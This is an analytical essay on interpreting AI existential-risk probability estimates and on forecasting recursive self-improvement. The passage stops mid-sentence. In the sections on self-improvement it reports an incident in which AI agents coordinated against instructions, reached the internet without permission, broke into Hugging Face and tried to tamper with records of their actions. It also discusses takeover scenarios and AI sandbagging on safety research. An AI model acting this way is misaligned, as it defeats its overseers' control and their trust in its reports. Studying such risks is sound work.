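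Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years. A journalist could truthfully report that researchers' estimates had fallen by about a third, using the mean, or that they had not changed, using the median.

The median and mean are closer together in groups that agree more. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for people who work on existential risks gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These respondents have thought hard about the subject, but few people who consider the risk negligible would choose that career or attend that meeting.

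### Percentages, odds and words

A survey of the general public that accompanied the 2022 tournament shows how much the wording of a question can change the answers. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 5%. Another version of the question first listed some unlikely events, including death by lightning at odds of 1 in 300,000, and required an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer to this version was one in tens of millions, roughly a million times lower.

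On a scale from 0 to 100, 1% looks like the smallest reasonable answer above "never". People who think extinction is very unlikely may therefore write 1% or 2% without believing the chance is that high. The other version is biased too, because someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike is likely to look for a number about that size or smaller. It also changed both the examples and the format, so the comparison doesn't show which one affected the answers.

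If AI researchers are affected in the same way, their 5% could stand for something tiny. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. A researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others gave 10% or more, which is too high to plausibly stand for a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher figures, though one would expect careful thought to correct this kind of error.

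These are good arguments about the researchers, who use probabilities at work, but they are less reassuring about the public, whose answers changed by a factor of a million. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment with this result, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

Polls that use words instead of numbers are even harder to interpret. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, 53% thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). If "somewhat likely" means more than 50%, the typical American has a higher p(doom) than Hinton. But when respondents to the 2022 tournament's public survey gave percentages, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%.

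The two surveys were taken three years apart, with a great deal of news in between, but their questions also differed. YouGov set no date, and people who answered "somewhat likely" may have meant little more than "I can imagine it". In a 2023 poll that did set dates, 66% of respondents called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely", and 46% said the same of the next fifty years. In the same poll, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI.

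### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Survey results can also be misreported even when respondents understood the question. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel turned to catastrophes in 2026, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One of the panel's early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

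The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's first report presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain how AI would develop could answer 23% if they expected a result between the moderate and rapid descriptions and thought 23% of colleagues would call it rapid. Another expert could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expected progress too slow for anyone to choose it.

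A reader on the forum where the institute had announced its results noticed the problem. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction changed the interpretation of the panel's answers, not the answers themselves, and they can't be used to calculate the probability that AI research will speed up so dramatically.

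## Why can two people give the same figure and mean different things?

Two people who both say 10% may differ on four things that the figure alone doesn't specify. The *event* might be the death of everyone, the death of a tenth of humanity, a permanent loss of control, or the loss of most of what the future could have held. The *horizon* is the date by which it must happen. Some estimates also have a *condition*, such as someone first building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Every forecaster also assumes some *human response*, anywhere from an unrestrained race to a worldwide halt.

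### Which question does the number answer?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists four readings of the term: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after artificial general intelligence arrives, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. King thinks there are about ten more. Different facts matter to each. A person who doubts that language models can ever lead to general intelligence has a good reason to give a low ten-year figure, but that doubt is irrelevant to the chance of dying once general intelligence exists, which depends on how quickly it would turn into superintelligence and how hard superintelligence is to align. If two people haven't agreed on a reading, they can argue without giving each other a reason to change either figure.

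The choice of event matters at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about disasters that kill a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, which humanity could survive and perhaps recover from. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which a commenter on King's post quotes, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without any deaths. Suppose AI systems leave people the solar system and good lives in it, but keep the rest of the galaxy and never let people catch up with them. Someone who cares most about humanity's potential may count this as doom, while many others would be delighted with it. A forecaster who thinks this is the most likely future could honestly give 10% for extinction and 90% for existential catastrophe.

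Another commenter on the post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice's figure is the chance that people will lose power to AI, and Bob's is the chance that AI will kill everyone. Bob puts the chance of losing power at 95% but considers it a worthwhile trade-off. They nearly agree on how likely the loss of power is and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but their p(doom) figures don't show this. King also agreed with a reader that a high p(doom) might have little to do with AI, since some people include nuclear war or bioterrorism.

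### Paul Christiano's many figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered several versions of the P(doom) question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his answers, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that people build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
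| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano could honestly have given a journalist 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom). The 20% is his probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and the 22% is his probability that AI takes over. Only 11 percentage points belong to both. The 20% also includes 9 points for outcomes where most people die without an AI takeover, while the other 11 points of the 22% are for takeovers where most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

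The horizon is also unusual because the ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI, so they have no fixed end date. The 7% for systems that AI builds comes closest to a forecast about the phase after self-improvement. But AI could set the pace of research well before all human mental work is obsolete, so some of the 15% belongs to that phase as well.

These estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. Christiano thought that without such effort, the 15% for systems built by people would be more like 50%. He found "no effort" hard to define, because a company might fix some dangerous faults just to make a better product. He asked readers to treat all his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that where he gave 50%, he might give 33% or 66% on another day.

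Christiano's more recent figures cover set periods. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, describes "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In Toronto that November, as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible, though he hoped governments would slow development down.

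The 22% has no date, the 15% covers only the period to September 2029, and the 50% assumes a race, so these figures don't show whether Christiano's overall estimate has risen or fallen. The clearest change is that he now puts a substantial part of the risk within the next few years.

His two one-year estimates are also hard to compare. In Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he said that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". But his September estimate of 4% already fits that description if one compares ratios, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He had probably become more worried, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI among the things that changed Christiano's view.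 It is unclear how far his estimate rose, and Constantin's "about 10%" is more definite than what he said.

### How figures change when people repeat them

In a September 2026 post backing Jacob Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", meaning by about September 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his sentence in full, but then describes the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

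The earlier date probably came from Coxon. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The two phrases are easy to confuse, especially when they appear a few lines apart, as in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. By 10 September, the year 2030 was in the title of Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), a response to a television interview with Coxon. Other outlets left out the date, as CBS News did in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

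GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried that AI might soon improve itself until it became a threat to humanity. This matters for comparing estimates because most of his figure seems to depend on self-improvement, though it is not strictly conditional on it. A reader who sees only ">10%" might think he was describing today's chatbots.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much vaguer in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he was asked about his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". The report gives no date for either outcome. His percentages add up to 100, so at least one of the phrases must also cover middling outcomes.

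TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the bad outcome broadly, to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described the same 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and linked to the Axios report. Shendruk listed Amodei at 10–25% after defining p(doom) as the probability of extinction. Reading the figure as a chance of extinction has some basis, since Axios had explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But Amodei used other words in his answer, and the Axios report does not mention "the next few decades".

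An estimate can also lose its conditions when someone repeats it. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, begins by saying that the odds of averting a takeover over the next year or so may be a coin toss at best. Christiano had given those odds for three years of development at full speed, and hoped for better. Wilkins also quotes Christiano's actual one-year figure, "maybe 20 percent", but that was for a wider event that included harm to people caught up in the consequences of misaligned AI.

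### Three figures near 10%

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a dashboard showing the median of four leading AI models' probability estimates for various disasters. Its estimate for 2100 looks similar to Hubinger's and Christiano's only when the details are left out.

| Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Assumed human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade | None stated, but his worry is AI that improves itself | Not stated |
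| Christiano, November 2026: more like 10% than 1% | AI takes over, and many people may survive | The next year | None | Developers may slow down; the risk is significantly higher if they don't |
| Four AI models, September 2026: 12.3% | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | None | Not stated |

The models' 12.3%, the most precise number in the table, is far more optimistic than Hubinger's figure, although it looks slightly more pessimistic. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must give that milder event a probability of more than 10% too. The models' estimate for it was 6%. Hubinger's and Christiano's figures can't be ranked this way, because a takeover next year might leave most people alive, and an extinction in 2035 would come too late to count towards Christiano's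 figure.

### Converting one horizon to another

People often compare figures that cover different periods by assuming the same risk every year. If the chance of disaster in any one year is *h*, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance of disaster within *n* years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% over ten years and the yearly risk is constant, that yearly risk is h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. The post appeared about 4.3 years before the end of 2030, so the chance of extinction by then would be 1 − (1 − 0.0105)^4.3, or about 4.4%. On these assumptions, changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030" while keeping the 10% figure more than doubled the risk by 2030. Over the 74 years to the end of 2100, the same yearly risk gives a chance of about 54%.

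The method suits a danger like river flooding, which is about as likely in one year as in the next. It fails if most of the danger falls in a few years around one transition, such as when AI begins to improve itself. Three forecasters could all give 10% for the next decade and still disagree widely about the century.

| What the forecaster expects | Doom by 2036 | Doom by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk every year | 10% | 54% |
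| A transition before 2036, with a 10% chance of doom and safety afterwards | 10% | 10% |
| An even chance of a transition before 2036 and certainty of one by 2100, with a 20% chance of doom whenever it comes | 10% | 20% |

Christiano's September figures imply that the yearly risk rises. A constant 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years, but he said 15%, which implies nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. The yearly risk varies much more in the AI models' forecasts, which were 0.01% for the first twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. After the first twelve months, the yearly risk is roughly 0.14% until the end of 2030, 0.29% from then until 2050 and 0.14% after that, so in these forecasts the most dangerous period is apparently the 2030s and 2040s.

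The institute's panel of human experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same three dates, which works out at between 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout. A group's estimates can imply a nearly constant risk like this even if none of its members expects one. If one expert expects a dangerous transition in 2032, another in 2045 and a third in 2080, their combined estimates can rise smoothly although each expects only one dangerous period.

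### Would words be clearer?

Some people would rather not hear a percentage because it can be misunderstood in so many ways. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people outside the field treat a 10% figure from an Anthropic alignment lead as an expert estimate. King advises people to drop the term "p(doom)", to name the exact event when talking to someone who understands probability, and to tell everyone else something like "It's risky."

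The usual reply is that defining the figure removes the ambiguity, while using a vaguer word adds to it. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, allowing for what governments will probably do" takes a few seconds longer to say than "10%" and specifies all four points. "I'm worried" could mean a 1% chance of extinction or a 60% chance of mass unemployment. One of King's commenters added that when people are told AI is risky, they can answer that all technologies are risky, and that it is hard to move the discussion forward without probabilities.

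Christiano's September statement supports this reply. Someone who read only the main text could have taken "a meaningful risk" to mean 1% or 40%, and would have needed the footnote to learn that he meant 4% in a year. Using words instead of a figure also didn't prevent the event from changing when it was reported. Chivers (2026) reported his remark about losing control under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, although Christiano had written only that most people could die.

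A definition does not address Gold's complaint that the number rests on little evidence. It also helps only if people pass it on. Hubinger stated the event, the probability and the time horizon in two short sentences, but within a week one headline had omitted the horizon and a newsletter had shortened it by almost six years.

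## Why is the outcome harder to forecast once AI systems improve themselves?

Most of the risk in Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% seems to come from AI that improves itself. Forecasters know much less about such AI than about existing models, because they can test existing models, see how they fail and revise their forecasts. Nobody can test a system that other AI systems have yet to design. Small mistakes also matter more, because a slightly different assumption about self-improvement can change a forecast from decades to a few years.

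### The evidence in each phase

In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an illustration of how AI could get out of human control. Forecasters can learn from it that AI agents will sometimes work together outside their instructions. In this case, people found out, and both OpenAI and outside researchers investigated.

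Forecasters can also check trends. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Over two years, the slower rate gives a 13-fold increase and the faster rate a 48-fold one. Anyone who used the slower rate in 2023 greatly underestimated the growth, but new measurements soon revealed the error.

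Nobody has any such measurements from after self-improvement, and the trends from before it may not continue, because human researchers produced them. Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 a model needs to do a day of a researcher's work. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so forecasters have to extend the earlier trends to a workforce a thousand or more times larger.

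Mistakes may also become harder to correct. When developers find a fault in a model today, they can retrain or withdraw the model. If a faulty model has already designed its successors, they may have the same fault, or one that the model deliberately introduced. People who no longer do the research could lose the skill to notice these faults. The long-run outcome may therefore depend on small differences between the first systems that design their successors, and those systems don't exist yet.

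The change from one phase to the other is gradual, so some evidence will arrive during it. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found in a rough calculation that AI's contribution to AI research could not yet keep progress accelerating without more people or computers, but that it seemed to be getting closer.

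### A model of the feedback loop

AI that improves AI doesn't necessarily improve it faster and faster. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* illustrates this with the world economy, which produces goods that help produce more goods. Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A simple model shows when this happens. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a fixed set of computers, and let *C* be all the research that anyone has ever done on it. Suppose that

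A = Cʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much software quality improves as research accumulates. If *r* = 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the quality of the software. If *r* is below 1, good ideas run out faster, and doubling the research less than doubles the quality.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast.

1. To double A, the total C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling did.
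2. The AI doing this research works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If *q* is that ratio and the first doubling takes one unit of time, twenty doublings take 1 + q + q² + … + q¹⁹ units and make the software about a million times better. The last column below assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the recent doubling time for AI training efficiency.

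| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Twenty doublings, in lengths of the first | If the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 164 | 61 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 20 | 7.5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 7.2 | 2.7 years |

The same uncertainty about r matters far less while people set the pace of research. If human researchers double the total amount of research every year, software quality doubles every 1/r years, so twenty doublings take 25 years when r is 0.8 and 16 years when it is 1.25. Once AI does the research, twenty doublings take more than twenty times as long in the slower case as in the faster one, because every gain or shortfall changes the speed of all later work.

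When r is 1.25, most of the progress also comes late. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the software doubles about three times in the first year, five times in the second, and the remaining twelve times in the following nine months. Progress in the first year would look fast but fairly ordinary.

### Is r above or below 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly a field's software improved with how quickly its research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with earlier ones, including those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column shows the simple model's result for each central value.

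| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range | Twenty doublings, in lengths of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 106 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the computing needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 13 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 7 |
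| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 4 |

Four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more confident that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research, but even their range of 1 to 4 starts at the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relied mainly on the chess estimate, which is below 1, but called the evidence inconclusive and advised preparing for explosive growth.

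The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the highest, but it may be too high. It comes from years when companies were also buying far more computers, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting paper authors, which is a rough measure.

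Even a perfect estimate of r would describe the past, and r can change. Chan and colleagues point out that it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Economists have tested equations like this one mostly on growth of a few percent a year. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several philosophers and other critics who think the premise of rapidly accelerating growth lacks support. Their criticism is fair if someone uses the model as a forecast, but it is weaker here, where the model is only meant to show how much depends on r, which nobody knows well.

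### Computers, experiments and waiting

The simple model leaves out the computers that researchers need to test their ideas. If 20 million AI researchers shared the same machines, they might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They used figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of people and computers changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, for example by designing better experiments, whereas if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back research however many researchers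 there are.

Whitfill and Wu's first version of the analysis gave an estimate of 2.58, well above 1. Their second version assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gave −0.10, effectively zero. Both versions used the same 27 observations but led to opposite conclusions about whether a shortage of computers would stop an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu had no firm basis for choosing between them. They also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

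Tadepalli adds that AI must get better at research in two ways at once. It has to perform a growing share of the tasks, or the remaining human work will slow everything down. It also has to do more work with each computer, or the same machines will have less capacity for each task as it takes on more of them. Tadepalli's estimate for the growing share of tasks was 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the estimate for efficiency was only 1.07. Both ranges extended below 1.

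The time each round of improvement takes also limits progress. In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, the faster AI does it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time needed for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed time, progress can still accelerate enormously, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Large training runs currently take three months or more, and although developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, no one knows how much they could improve it that way.

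Even if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, progress can still speed up through larger improvements in each round. Ord warns that such jumps would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. People might have three months between models and still find that the next one was far more capable than anything they had tested.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his view of the future, and says that progress could "fizzle out" for lack of computing power or "go vertical". This uncertainty shows in his estimates of the time between AI that can do 90% of office jobs and a "point of no return", after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than 3 years and a 25% chance that it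 will be 50 years or longer.

### Vinge's limit on prediction

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised a more basic objection to such forecasts in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that once people created intelligence greater than their own, their models of the future would stop working. Science fiction writers had already found that they could not convincingly write characters much cleverer than themselves. Anyone who could predict exactly what a superhuman mind would do in every situation could already think as well as it does.

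This is a good argument against detailed stories about what superintelligence will invent or how it would take over. Someone who assigns a 3% probability to a particular plot involving an engineered virus has little basis for the figure. But a forecaster can know something about a result without knowing the steps. Vinge also treated the future as partly predictable. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible consequences.

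His argument also starts to apply only after self-improvement is under way. AI systems could do most AI research while people still understood them reasonably well. If r is below 1, that period might last for decades.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the end point

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that nobody can predict how events will unfold, but they think the outcome is much easier to predict. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the problem to playing against a strong chess program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can be almost certain of losing.

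A beginner can safely predict losing to a game-playing program because the program is trying to win and such programs have beaten weaker players countless times. A forecaster has no record of contests between people and superintelligence, and must also judge whether a superintelligence would work against people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, more or less by default. They argue that training rewards an AI's behaviour without letting developers choose its aims, so it will probably end up with strange ones, and that most aims would be served by taking resources people need to live.

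Most of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would be hostile. Greater intelligence makes it easier to predict who would win a conflict, but it doesn't by itself settle what the AI would want. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a hostile superintelligence would win, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that a superintelligence would be hostile. They should put the chance of such a defeat at 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%, if superintelligence is built. Alexander puts the chance that the first AIs past his point of no return will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, given companies' current safety efforts, and at 50% if companies did only what ordinary business incentives encourage.

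Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people get only one try at keeping a powerful AI under control. Developers can test their safety methods on AI that is too weak to take over, and fix any that fail. Eventually they must rely on those methods with an AI that is strong enough to take over, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be able to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

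They draw the line at the point where an AI becomes able to take over, which may not be when it starts improving itself. In the book's main story, the AI becomes dangerous before it can safely build a smarter version of itself, because it has not worked out how to make a successor share its aims. The two events could still happen close together if self-improvement is fast, and then a safety method that worked on one model might have to work on a far stronger one within months.

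The argument shows convincingly that success in tests before the transition is weaker evidence than it looks, but not that the methods will fail. First attempts can succeed, as NASA's first attempt to land on Mars did in 1976, although its engineers didn't face an adversary. How informative a test is depends on how much the tested system differs from the first dangerous one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people will have tested their methods on something very close to that system. If the first dangerous system is a hundred times more capable than the model before it, the old tests may provide little evidence.

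Alexander suggests that the crucial try might go better than the earlier ones, because AI good enough to solve the alignment problem could arrive before AI able to take over, and millions of copies could then work on the problem. Self-improvement would then reduce the risk as well as add to it. But he admits that such AI might only pretend to do its best on safety research, and that alignment may be harder to automate than tasks whose answers are easy to check.

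### Gradual change and early warnings

Some people expect AI to do limited damage before it can do unlimited damage, which would give people a warning. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous. He is uneasy about "in-the-limit" reasoning, which applies conclusions about such an AI to systems expected within a decade or two. The dangers may appear earlier in milder forms, and people may adapt to advanced AI as they did to electricity and the internet.

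The Hugging Face incident supports his view. Agents evaded their restrictions, coordinated with one another and tried to hide what they were doing. People had predicted this behaviour from far more powerful systems, yet the damage was limited. His essay has held up less well on self-improvement, which he listed in 2023 among the older worries that might not apply to near-term AI. Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic.

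His objection is strongest against someone who goes straight from "superintelligence would be dangerous" to "the next few models will kill us". It applies less if the next few models build the superintelligence. The limit may then be close, and whether people see the milder forms for long enough to learn from them depends largely on r and on the size of each jump.

Warnings also have to persuade people. Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid of AI as the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them of terrorism. He gives a 50% chance that one will come before the point of no return. A hostile but foolish AI might act too early and get caught. But people might never give such an AI control of anything important, and they might dismiss a small failure as an ordinary software fault. A more capable AI might wait.

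A warning is useful only if people can respond before the next danger arrives. When r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the twentieth takes about ten years, long enough to investigate an accident, pass a law and see whether it works. When r is 1.25, the twentieth doubling takes about ten days. Training runs may prevent doublings this fast, but even several months would give a legislature little time to respond.

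### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. In their example, AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

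They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They argue that most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. Such tasks would include much of the mathematics that helped change Paul Christiano's mind. In their own first tests of open-ended research, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. Chan and colleagues cite a contrary case in which an automated system's paper passed peer review, although for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Both results concern systems that may soon be out of date, but they help explain why AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still depend on people to decide what was worth studying.

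Their view is persuasive as a forecast of AI's economic effects, but it is less reassuring about self-improvement, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or other businesses to adopt it. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields 4 years after it becomes able to do 90% of office jobs, but will take 10 years to actually be doing even half of them. If he is right, the most dangerous systems could exist while most workplaces are still adjusting to earlier ones.

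An AI that escapes control also doesn't need an organisation's approval, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. It would still face physical delays, because factories, laboratory experiments and supply chains take time, and an AI that needed them might have to work through human institutions for years. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore reduces the estimated risk more in scenarios where AI needs a lot of human cooperation than in those where it needs mainly computers.

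### Why not 50%?

If forecasters with so little evidence give every outcome an equal chance, their estimate of doom depends on how they divide up the outcomes, even when they have learned nothing new about AI. If the outcomes are "doom" and "no doom", the chance of doom is 50%. If they are "everyone dies", "people survive but permanently lose control" and "people stay in control", it rises to 67%, because two of the three count as doom. Splitting the last outcome into a world that shares power with AI and a world that bans it brings the chance back to 50%.

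In Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, each using different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, an intelligence explosion occurred 49% of the time. Tadepalli says plainly that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, though readers could easily mistake it for a measured version of the 50% above. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency alone could therefore move an estimate based on these simulations most of the way to 0% or 100%. An explosion is also not the same as doom, and the simulations contain no information about the aims of the resulting AI.

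Sempere argues more carefully that the higher someone's probability is, the more unknown factors should pull it towards 50%. This is good advice for someone who is almost certain, because any long argument may contain a mistake. But they should move towards 50% only if that is what they would believe without the argument.

Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of doom after self-improvement, and a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound. The forecaster also needs a fallback estimate in case it is unsound. With a fallback of 50%, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. With a fallback of 10%, it is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. A sceptic who is equally confident in an argument that implies 2% would reach 16.4% with the first fallback and 4.4% with the second, nearly a fourfold difference. Forecasters therefore need separate reasons for their fallback,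 such as how often AI systems already act against their instructions or how well people have controlled other dangerous technologies.

Ignorance doesn't justify a figure near zero either. Nobody has seen self-improving AI in operation, so there would be no record of it causing a catastrophe whether the risk was 1% or 60%.

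## How much should an estimate change when AI progress speeds up?

When AI progress speeds up, how much a person should change their p(doom) depends on how surprising the news is to them and on how much more dangerous they think the world would be with recursive self-improvement than without it. Two people with the same p(doom) can differ on both, so the same event may triple one person's estimate and barely change the other's.

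### Two ways to reach 9.7%

Let D stand for doom by 2100 and R for the arrival of recursive self-improvement by then. Since R either happens or doesn't, the overall probability of doom is a weighted average of two conditional estimates:

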